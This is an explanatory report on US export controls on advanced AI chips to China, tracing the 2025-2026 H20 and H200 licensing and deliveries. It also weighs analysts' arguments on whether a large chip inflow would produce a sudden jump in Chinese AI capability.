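# Capability jumps when restricted states regain access to advanced compute

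## Export controls, compute and what would count as a jump

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. Since then, Chinese laboratories have kept training models with the chips they could get and have improved their algorithms. One question for export policy is whether China's AI systems would suddenly become much more capable if the country suddenly obtained many more advanced chips. Those chips could come from looser US policy, smuggling or new Chinese factories.

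A restricted state is a country to which the United States bars exports of advanced AI chips or allows them only under licence. China is the main example. Exports to several Gulf states also need licences, but on easier terms.

### What the chips do

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer combines with an input by multiplying and adding. Most of this work is matrix multiplication. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for games, suit it well because they do huge numbers of these operations in parallel.

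Compute is the amount of processing, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses as its benchmark chip the Nvidia H100, which costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 in a year of uninterrupted work. The biggest models need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working together, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so buyers need more than raw speed. The links between chips limit how well thousands of them can share one job. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, limits how fast a chip can run a large model, because the parameters must move repeatedly from memory to the processor.

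Laboratories use compute in three ways. Training compute is the operations used to produce a model. Training doesn't have to be repeated for each copy, because anyone who holds the model's parameters can copy them to any number of machines. Inference compute is the operations used to run the finished model, and every use requires more of it. Experiment compute goes to trial runs that test research ideas, and it can be the largest share. The Carnegie Endowment reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, and the remainder had to cover both training and serving its public models. A laboratory's total stock of chips is therefore a poor guide to the size of its training runs.

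Training and inference are also less distinct than the definitions suggest. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. In *GATE*, ten to a hundred times more inference compute is roughly equivalent to ten times more training compute. This substitution stops working after a few factors of ten, and further gains then require a larger training run. Within those limits, a laboratory that receives new chips could get better results from its existing model months before it has trained a new one.

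### Effective compute

Better algorithms do the same job with fewer operations. The compute-equivalent gain of an algorithm is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance, so a method that matches an old model's score with a third of the operations has a gain of 3. Multiply together all such gains since a fixed reference year and the result is algorithmic efficiency, A. Effective compute is then

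effective compute = A × C,

where C is training compute.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the reference year, when A is 1. Two years later it runs the same number of operations on the same chips, but its algorithms have improved threefold each year. A is now 9 and effective compute is 9 × 10^25. If the laboratory then gets enough chips to run four times as many operations, effective compute rises to 3.6 × 10^26.

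The threefold rate is only a plausible round number. The studies behind *GATE* found that the compute needed for a given score halves every 9 to 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), puts the gains higher, at about 3 to 6 times a year.

Treating A as a single number has a more basic problem, which Epoch AI lists among the limitations of its own model. An algorithmic improvement may be worth more at one scale of computation than at another. For these scale-dependent algorithms, A changes when C does.

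### What the 2022 and 2023 controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, defines controlled chips by their performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two tests at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
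- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was handling, came to 4,800 or more.

A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by bit length makes the two figures comparable, since shorter numbers are easier to process. The agency reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial. The same rule restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence.

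The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid it by designing a chip that failed one. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), these were basically the barred A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips, and the H800 also lost some high-precision arithmetic, which matters little for AI.

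The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November that year, closed this route by dropping the data-transfer test. It named the second measure total processing performance (TPP) and added performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. A data-centre chip now falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have split one large processor into several small ones and sold them together. A second class covers weaker chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

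Nvidia again designed a chip to fit just under the limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, and the H20 has plenty of it, which made the chip rather good for inference even though it was weak for training.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries, including the Gulf states, that Washington lists over national security, missile proliferation or arms embargoes, because chips might pass through them to China. The agency presumes approval for exports outside China and the embargoed countries, unless the buyer is headquartered in China or an embargoed country. Chinese companies therefore also need a licence for their data centres abroad. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the controls do not stop an unsanctioned Chinese firm from renting time on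 chips that someone else owns in another country.

The table sets out the chips that matter most. TPP figures are theoretical peaks, and the legal column concerns sales to China.

| Chip | TPP | TPP relative to H200 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 3.35 | Legal under the 2022 rule, barred by the 2023 rule |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 | Needs a licence |
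| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 56,000 | 3.54 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 0.8 | 3.2 | Chinese product, not a US export |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 (PR), 4.0 (DT) | Chinese product, not a US export |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the line between the H200 and the B300. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Before that change, the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could offer China. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. It has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200.

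Some of these figures overstate the chips' performance. The B300 reaches its peak on 4-bit numbers, and its lead over the H200 is smaller at the 16-bit precision that the older chips were built around. The 910C's theoretical peak is close to the H200's, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found it performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, which has the same processor as the H200 and slower memory. Measured performance is the better guide because a theoretical peak doesn't account for software or the time a processor spends waiting for data.

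Huawei gives the 950's speed as 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which ranks it below its predecessor on the American measure, but the chip adds support for new low-precision number formats. Its two versions share one processor and differ in memory. Epoch AI lists the 950DT, the version with faster memory, for the fourth quarter of 2026.

Counting chips is misleading when they are this unequal. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. About 1.9 million of the projected Chinese chips were H20s or B20s, a related model. If all 1.9 million were H20s, they would have the processing power of only about 285,000 H200s. Converting a mixed stock to H200-equivalents in this way makes it easier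 to compare, but the unit leaves out memory and so understates the H20's usefulness for inference.

### The idea of a hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a state in which existing algorithms could use far more hardware than is available, so additional hardware would improve capabilities immediately. Some writers use the phrase for the reverse case, in which chips accumulate until someone finds an algorithm that can exploit them. Normally a laboratory buys chips as its methods improve, so its algorithms and compute advance together. An export control limits compute but not algorithmic progress. When chips do arrive, the laboratory can run its existing methods on a larger scale without inventing anything first.

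In the formula, the proportional jump depends on the increase in chips, so the algorithmic progress built up during a longer restriction does not make it bigger. Four times the chips gives four times the effective compute whether A is 1 or 9. Years of algorithmic progress raise the laboratory's starting level and make each new chip worth more in absolute terms (nine reference-year operations for every real one, in the example above), but they don't change the multiplier. Arguing that scarcity makes the jump larger requires a further claim, for instance that methods developed under scarcity work even better on big clusters, and the jump would be smaller if they work worse there.

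The overhang also depends on chips being the resource in short supply. A laboratory that lacks electricity, data or experienced engineers may gain little in the first year from having ten times as much hardware, even if its algorithms could use it.

### Three meanings of a jump

An inflow is a rise in a restricted state's chip supply well above its earlier trend. A jump is a gain in capability that follows an inflow and is clearly faster than the earlier trend. People who discuss jumps may mean any of three outcomes, and one can happen without the others.

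The least demanding is an absolute gain, in which the country's models become better than they were. Almost any inflow that reaches a competent laboratory will produce one. In the example, effective compute had been growing threefold a year through algorithms alone, so a fourfold increase equals about 15 months of the laboratory's earlier progress. Whether it amounts to a jump depends on timing. If the chips are installed and running within a few months, the break with the trend is obvious. If the same fourfold increase is spread over three years, it contributes an extra factor of about 1.6 a year, which an observer could easily attribute to good research.

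An absolute gain in capability does not necessarily narrow the capability gap, which is the number of months by which a country's best models trail the best in the world. The gap also depends on how fast the leaders advance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). If the leading laboratory grows at that pace and has ten times the effective compute of the restricted one, it is 12 months ahead. A fourfold inflow of compute, put to use immediately, cuts the ratio from 10 to 2.5 and the gap to just under 5 months. With no further deliveries, the follower then grows only threefold a year, through better algorithms, while the leader still grows tenfold, so the gap returns to 12 months after about 14 months. If the chips had sat in warehouses for those 14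 months, the follower would still have gained fourfold when it switched them on, but it would have been 12 months behind, just as it was when they were delivered.

This gap is measured only between the best models, so the distribution of chips inside the country matters as well as the total. CSIS argues that China can stay far behind in national compute and still match American laboratories if it concentrates enough chips in one of its own. Dividing the same inflow of chips among a dozen companies might improve a dozen models a little and leave the gap about the same.

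The third outcome is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. A single delivery of chips raises the level of effective compute, but by itself it doesn't change the growth rate afterwards, which in the example returns to threefold a year. For the rate to stay higher, deliveries have to keep growing, or experiments run on the chips have to speed up the discovery of better algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment also describes a commercial route of compounding returns, in which more chips make better products and the revenue pays for more research. A lasting rise would matter far more over a decade than a gap that closes for a year, but it is the hardest outcome to recognise. The first model trained after an inflow would look much the same in either case, and only later models would show whether the pace had changed.

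## What the 2025 and 2026 approvals delivered

An American chip needs an export license from Washington and import approval from Beijing to reach a Chinese laboratory. The two governments rarely agreed in 2025 and 2026. Washington licensed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for Chinese buyers, but journalists have traced deliveries of only tens of thousands.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The company sold about $4.6 billion worth of the chip in the quarter that ended that month, and then sales stopped. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

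Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that in August 2025 Chinese regulators issued guidance steering state-backed bodies and infrastructure projects away from the H20, and many of them cancelled their contracts. A summary of *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* puts H20 revenue at about $50 million for the quarter to 26 October 2025, roughly 1 per cent of the figure two quarters earlier. The trade did not resume, so a forecast of China's chip supply based on US policy alone would have been wrong.

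### The H200 decision

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, since the H200 has 6.7 times the TPP. Tom's Hardware describes Washington's shift as one from outright denial to managed access. Officials hoped that selling an older Nvidia chip would weaken China's drive to build its own, and that withholding Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, would preserve the US lead.

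The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a licensing policy in January 2026. Its rule attached conditions to the new case-by-case review:

- Nvidia may send China no more than half as much of a given chip, measured by processing power, as it ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go on to China.
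- The buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

The United States charges a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the country on their way from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but routing the chips through the United States lets the government collect the money as an import duty.

### How many chips Washington licensed

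Washington cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia H200s, Reuters reported in May (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The quantities became public on 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, about a quarter (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The total includes AMD chips, so it is not a count of H200s.

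Press reports disagree about how many chips each firm may buy. Some give 75,000, while *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives up to 100,000. The licence records fit the lower number better. They show 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Most likely, 75,000 was the allowance for one licensed buyer and the Tencent group held two such allowances. A group's total would then depend on how many of its companies obtained licences. The 100,000 figure may be a loose average, since 879,868 chips shared among ten firms comes to about 88,000 each, but it matches neither of the two allowances Inquisitr gives.

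### Beijing's limits

Chinese officials wanted to keep these purchases small. Soon after Trump's announcement, they met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s the companies wanted and what for. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators considered requiring companies to buy Chinese processors, such as Huawei's or Cambricon's, as a condition of importing H200s.

By July 2026, Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

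This split makes sense if the aim is to protect domestic chipmakers without holding back the best laboratories. Training is where Chinese firms most want Nvidia's hardware and software, and inference gives Huawei and the others a large market to grow in. The split also makes a US licence a poor guide to how many chips a company will get. If 200,000 chips were divided evenly among the ten cleared buyers, each would get 20,000, against a US allowance of 75,000 or more.

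### From licence to working chip

AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". The first sizeable deliveries came a few weeks later, and by 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story. On 6 November Reuters reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

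The published figures describe different stages, and adding them together would count some chips twice.

| Stage | Reported quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to Washington | 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips | Released November 2026 |
| US licences | 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips | Released November 2026 |
| Import approvals expected from Beijing | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 |
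| Nvidia's licensed sales | $2.4 billion, or very roughly 80,000 chips | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | 6 November 2026 |
| Deliveries to companies in mainland China | About 10,000 H200s each for several firms | 6 November 2026 |
| Installed and running | No public figure | |

The estimate of 80,000 chips assumes a price of $30,000 each, about what an H100 costs. It could be far from the true number, because Nvidia's sales figure covers its whole Hopper generation and may include other models. Still, it is of the same order of magnitude as the deliveries, since eight firms with 10,000 chips each would account for all of it. The sales would account for only a fraction of the reported stockpile.

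Installation matters most for capability, but outsiders know less about it than about any other stage. A company that took delivery in August may have had its chips running within weeks, or it may still be waiting for data centre space. The deliveries therefore set an upper limit on how many licensed H200s were running on the mainland in November. Some chips also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but Reuters's sources gave no number for them.

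Mainland prices suggest that the deliveries did little to relieve the shortage. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October the asking price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan, or more than $100,000 a chip.

### The chips in Hong Kong

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse should therefore have left the United States under an export licence, but it still needs Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland, and Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

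If the report of 600,000 chips is right, this stockpile is China's fastest way to get a large number of advanced chips. The chips are already made and at the border. Together they have about twice the processing power of the 1.9 million H20s and B20s that CSIS projected China would have at the end of 2025, assuming those were all H20s. If Beijing changed its mind, they could enter China in much less time than it takes to build a chip factory or negotiate a new export policy.

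The 600,000 figure deserves some caution, however, because it comes from two anonymous sources. In July, Kessler testified that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*), so nearly all of the 600,000 would have had to arrive in the following four months. Nvidia would also have needed to increase H200 output considerably, since in December 2025 it was giving those chips a low priority to make newer ones.

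### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026) reports that Nvidia also announced a committee that day to oversee its compliance with national security requirements and export controls.

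Stopping licensed sales to China costs Nvidia little. In the quarter to 25 October, those sales brought in $2.4 billion, or 2.2 per cent of the company's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Nvidia's August forecast for the quarter had assumed no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China.

The halt ends new licensed deliveries for now, but it doesn't remove chips that have already reached Hong Kong. The political argument also continues. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also faces questions from senators about the sales.

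### Three million workstation cards

Chinese companies have meanwhile tried to buy a weaker chip that needs no licence, Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, according to a Reuters report of 20 October carried by BNN Bloomberg as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million.

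The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card with 84 gigabytes of memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). The memory is GDDR7, the type used in gaming cards, which is slower than the H200's HBM. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fits on a single card, with some room left for the data it is working on. A model with 600 billion parameters needs at least eight cards, which have to exchange data constantly.

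That makes the card useful for inference, especially with small and medium-sized models. Buyers mainly want it for this purpose, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. Laboratories could also use it for small experiments. It is a poor choice for training a frontier model because Nvidia didn't design it for large clusters, but it could help with training indirectly if a company moves its chatbot traffic to the new cards and frees its better chips.

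The size of the orders is misleading, partly because each card has much less processing power than an H200. The 2023 rule does not control chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. If the RTX Pro 5500 qualifies under that rule, it has at most 30 per cent of the H200's processing power.

Most of the orders will also go unfilled, at least for some time. One of Reuters's sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 per cent of their orders, and another said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million cards worldwide in 2027. Commercial deliveries should begin in the first quarter of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, which cites a Bloomberg report from early November, gives a lower figure of tens of thousands of cards over the next few months,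 or about 1 per cent of the orders.

Ten per cent of 6 million orders would be 600,000 cards, equal to at most 180,000 H200s in processing power. One per cent would be 60,000 cards, equal to at most 18,000 H200s, which is less than ByteDance and Tencent together received in August.

Beijing seems more relaxed about these cards than about the H200. *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (The News International, 2026) reports that in September the industry ministry asked large technology companies for their purchasing plans and signalled that it might allow the imports. The companies' attitude has also changed. Stan reports that they showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025 because they hoped Washington would soon let them buy something better.

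### The November 2026 rule on remote access

These figures cover only chips that enter China or Hong Kong. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which could include Blackwell models that they have no realistic chance of importing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on physical shipments.

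The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s or 214 B300s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training cluster. The rule adds together data centres that share workloads over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several sites.

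The rule also covers existing arrangements. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. After that they may "face future export restrictions". Some may withdraw sooner, because Nvidia has warned its customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

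The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt. The rule restores the earlier licence requirement for the Gulf states. It is interim, and the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change.

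How much Chinese laboratories lose will depend on how many licences the agency grants and how well it can find out who is renting which chips. If enforcement is strict, a company could receive 10,000 H200s at home and lose access to a larger number of better chips abroad. Its total compute would fall even though the import figures showed an inflow.

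## The case for a large and fast gain

Analysts at three American research institutes, the Institute for Progress, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), have argued that a large inflow of chips would quickly strengthen Chinese AI. They say China lacks little except chips. In their view, its laboratories already have the researchers and methods to use more hardware and can make up for older chips by using more of them, so new chips would help as soon as they were running. All three institutes made these forecasts while warning against large chip sales to China.

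### Why chips would be the scarce input

Chris McGuire, a former US official, writes in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), China also produces more science and engineering doctorates than the United States and can generate several times as much electricity. National generating capacity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a laboratory needs the power at a finished data centre. But Chinese engineers have experience with large clusters. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 model in June 2026 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

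Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, think nearly every imported American chip would add to China's total, because Chinese factories can't meet domestic demand. The gain would be smaller if imports replaced Chinese chips, but they think this is unlikely. Even if Beijing required state bodies to buy everything Huawei makes, private laboratories would still want more chips.

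The laboratories would also need to write little new software. Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips, and DeepSeek already owns H800s, which belong to the same Hopper generation as the H200. Khan and colleagues contrast this with DeepSeek's failed attempt, under government pressure, to train on Huawei chips.

This is the hardware overhang argument applied to China. For it to hold, Chinese algorithms have to keep working at a larger scale, but they don't have to be better than American ones.

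### What Chinese companies have reported

According to McGuire, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Premier Li Qiang have both named US chip controls as the biggest constraint on Chinese AI. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek repeated the complaint in its December 2025 technical paper for the V3.2 model.

In 2026 the shortage began to affect customers. Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model in July because demand exceeded its compute, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (Caixin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's users ran into chat limits from 15 November, and that Chinese laboratories were releasing new models more slowly.

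Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the company's rented and owned compute were both constrained. He said training would inevitably suffer and the next version of its Hunyuan model might take longer, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). The Chinese technology newsletter 卫夕指北 (2026) writes in *小微日活3000万* that the new US rule on remote access had just led Tencent to leave some prepaid compute contracts. Chi and Xu report that on 6 December Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

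Executives have an obvious reason to blame a disappointing model on chips rather than poor research. Moonshot's pause is stronger evidence because turning away paying customers costs money. These accounts also show that companies need chips for different purposes. According to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026), Lau said Tencent's models are efficient enough that Chinese chips could fully support inference. Extra Nvidia chips would therefore mainly help Tencent with training, and the benefit would arrive with its next model. Moonshot could have used them to serve customers immediately.

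MiniMax's response to the shortage also shows how an overhang can build up. Its engineers redesigned the model so that its calculations use only about 0.2 per cent of the data, and Yan said M4 was 55 times as efficient overall as it had been two months earlier. If the same methods work on larger clusters, they would also improve efficiency on new chips.

### Building large clusters from older chips

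The H200 dates from 2024, but its age matters less than a laptop's would. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the number of chips China can amass matters far more than which ones it buys, since a laboratory can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. According to Khan and colleagues, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

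They also work out how much more a laboratory would pay to match a cluster of B300s with H200s. On 8-bit numbers, an eight-chip B300 server performs 36 × 10^15 operations a second and an H200 server 16 × 10^15, so the laboratory needs 2.25 H200 servers for every B300 server. At typical rental prices of $22.58 and $41.24 an hour, the H200 servers cost about 1.23 times as much in total. They need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and about 1.52 times as much energy. In the B300 cluster, servers make up 71 per cent of the cost, networking 19 per cent and energy 10 per cent. The relative cost is therefore

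0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45.

Khan and colleagues round this to a premium of 50 per cent and expect the Chinese government to pay some of it. The calculation assumes that Chinese buyers pay roughly what Americans pay. At October 2026 mainland asking prices of more than $100,000 a chip, the premium would be far higher.

For inference, Nvidia advertises a 30-fold advantage for its Blackwell systems over the H200. Khan and colleagues cut this to about 1.7 by dividing out factors of 2 for comparing different number formats, 3.5 for assuming poorly networked H200s, and 2.5 for ignoring the H200's lower price. They allow a gap of up to five times for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Chinese laboratories often build models of this type. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, for example, uses about 17 billion of its 285 billion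 parameters at a time.

### How far the American lead could shrink

Khan and colleagues forecast that the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, if China neither imported nor smuggled any American chips. Unlimited H200 exports would cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. These ratios cover a single year's production and leave out the chips each country already has.

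The starting figures come from the Institute for Progress's earlier study of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Trump declined to approve for sale to China. The study assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, with three-quarters going to US buyers, and that China would make the equivalent of 167,000. That gives the United States 31 times as much new compute as China, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

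The range of 21 to 49 depends on the number format. Khan and colleagues put the advantage at 21 if everyone uses 8-bit numbers. A B300 can do three times as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, while the H200 and Huawei's chips can't process 4-bit numbers directly. They count about 70 per cent of American output as able to benefit, which makes the average American chip 2.4 times as productive (0.3 + 0.7 × 3) and raises the advantage to about 49. In late 2025, they found no company getting this extra speed from 4-bit arithmetic in training.

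The choice of number format also affects the forecast with exports. The United States' advantage falls to between 1.3 and 4.0 times with 8-bit numbers, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit numbers. The paper's summary gives 1.2 where its detailed results give 1.3. The headline range of 1.2 to 6.7 therefore combines the worst case for the United States with 8-bit numbers and the best case with 4-bit numbers.

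Within each format, the result depends on how much China buys and whether chipmakers can produce extra chips to meet the demand. The B30A study shows the effect of each:

| Chinese purchases in 2026 | US advantage if production can expand | US advantage if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
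| 31% or 45% of the whole US industry's AI-chip revenue | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

The 26 per cent figure matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The share would be 45 per cent if Chinese companies stockpiled chips as they stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024. The bottom row shows the case in which even companies such as Google and Amazon, which normally keep their chips for their own data centres, would sell chips to China or build data centres there.

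The H200 forecast keeps China's spending the same but assumes that the money buys only 70 per cent as much compute. It also caps Chinese subsidies at $15 billion and allows for China smuggling some Blackwells. Even its mildest export scenario is roughly two million H200s, about twice what the January 2026 rule would allow. Of the assumptions in the table, Chinese demand affects the forecast most and depends most on politics.

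When production is limited, chips made for China can displace chips for American buyers. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) finds that H200s and B200s use the same memory stacks, so making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. The United States would then lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained.

However, that applies only to new chips. Nvidia had an estimated 950,000 H200s in stock in early 2026, and the Institute for Progress finds only weak evidence that selling them would deprive American customers. The stock was large enough to supply most of the sales the rule allowed, as well as the 600,000 chips later reported in Hong Kong. Selling chips from this stock to China would raise its compute without reducing America's much.

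### How much compute China would gain

McGuire's December 2025 forecast assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would at least triple the compute China could add that year. China would not be able to make that much compute itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029. Three million chips would be about 9 per cent of Nvidia's output by processing power, which McGuire considers modest because China used to provide 20 to 25 per cent of the company's revenue.

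Later forecasts were smaller because the January rule set a cap of half of US sales. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, put the cap at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents (CNAS (2026)). IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the cap would at first rise by 150,000 a quarter as Nvidia and AMD sold more chips in the US. McGuire estimates one million H200s, and potentially another million H100s.

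IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* also gives 250 per cent, for one million H200s, but compares them only with the domestic chips that China would install in 2026. The IAPS figure makes sense only if it uses the same comparison. If 890,000 H200s were 250 per cent of China's entire stock, that stock would be equivalent to only 356,000 H200s. The 1.9 million H20s and B20s in the CSIS projection would account for about 285,000 of those, leaving about 71,000 for the other 2.7 million chips.

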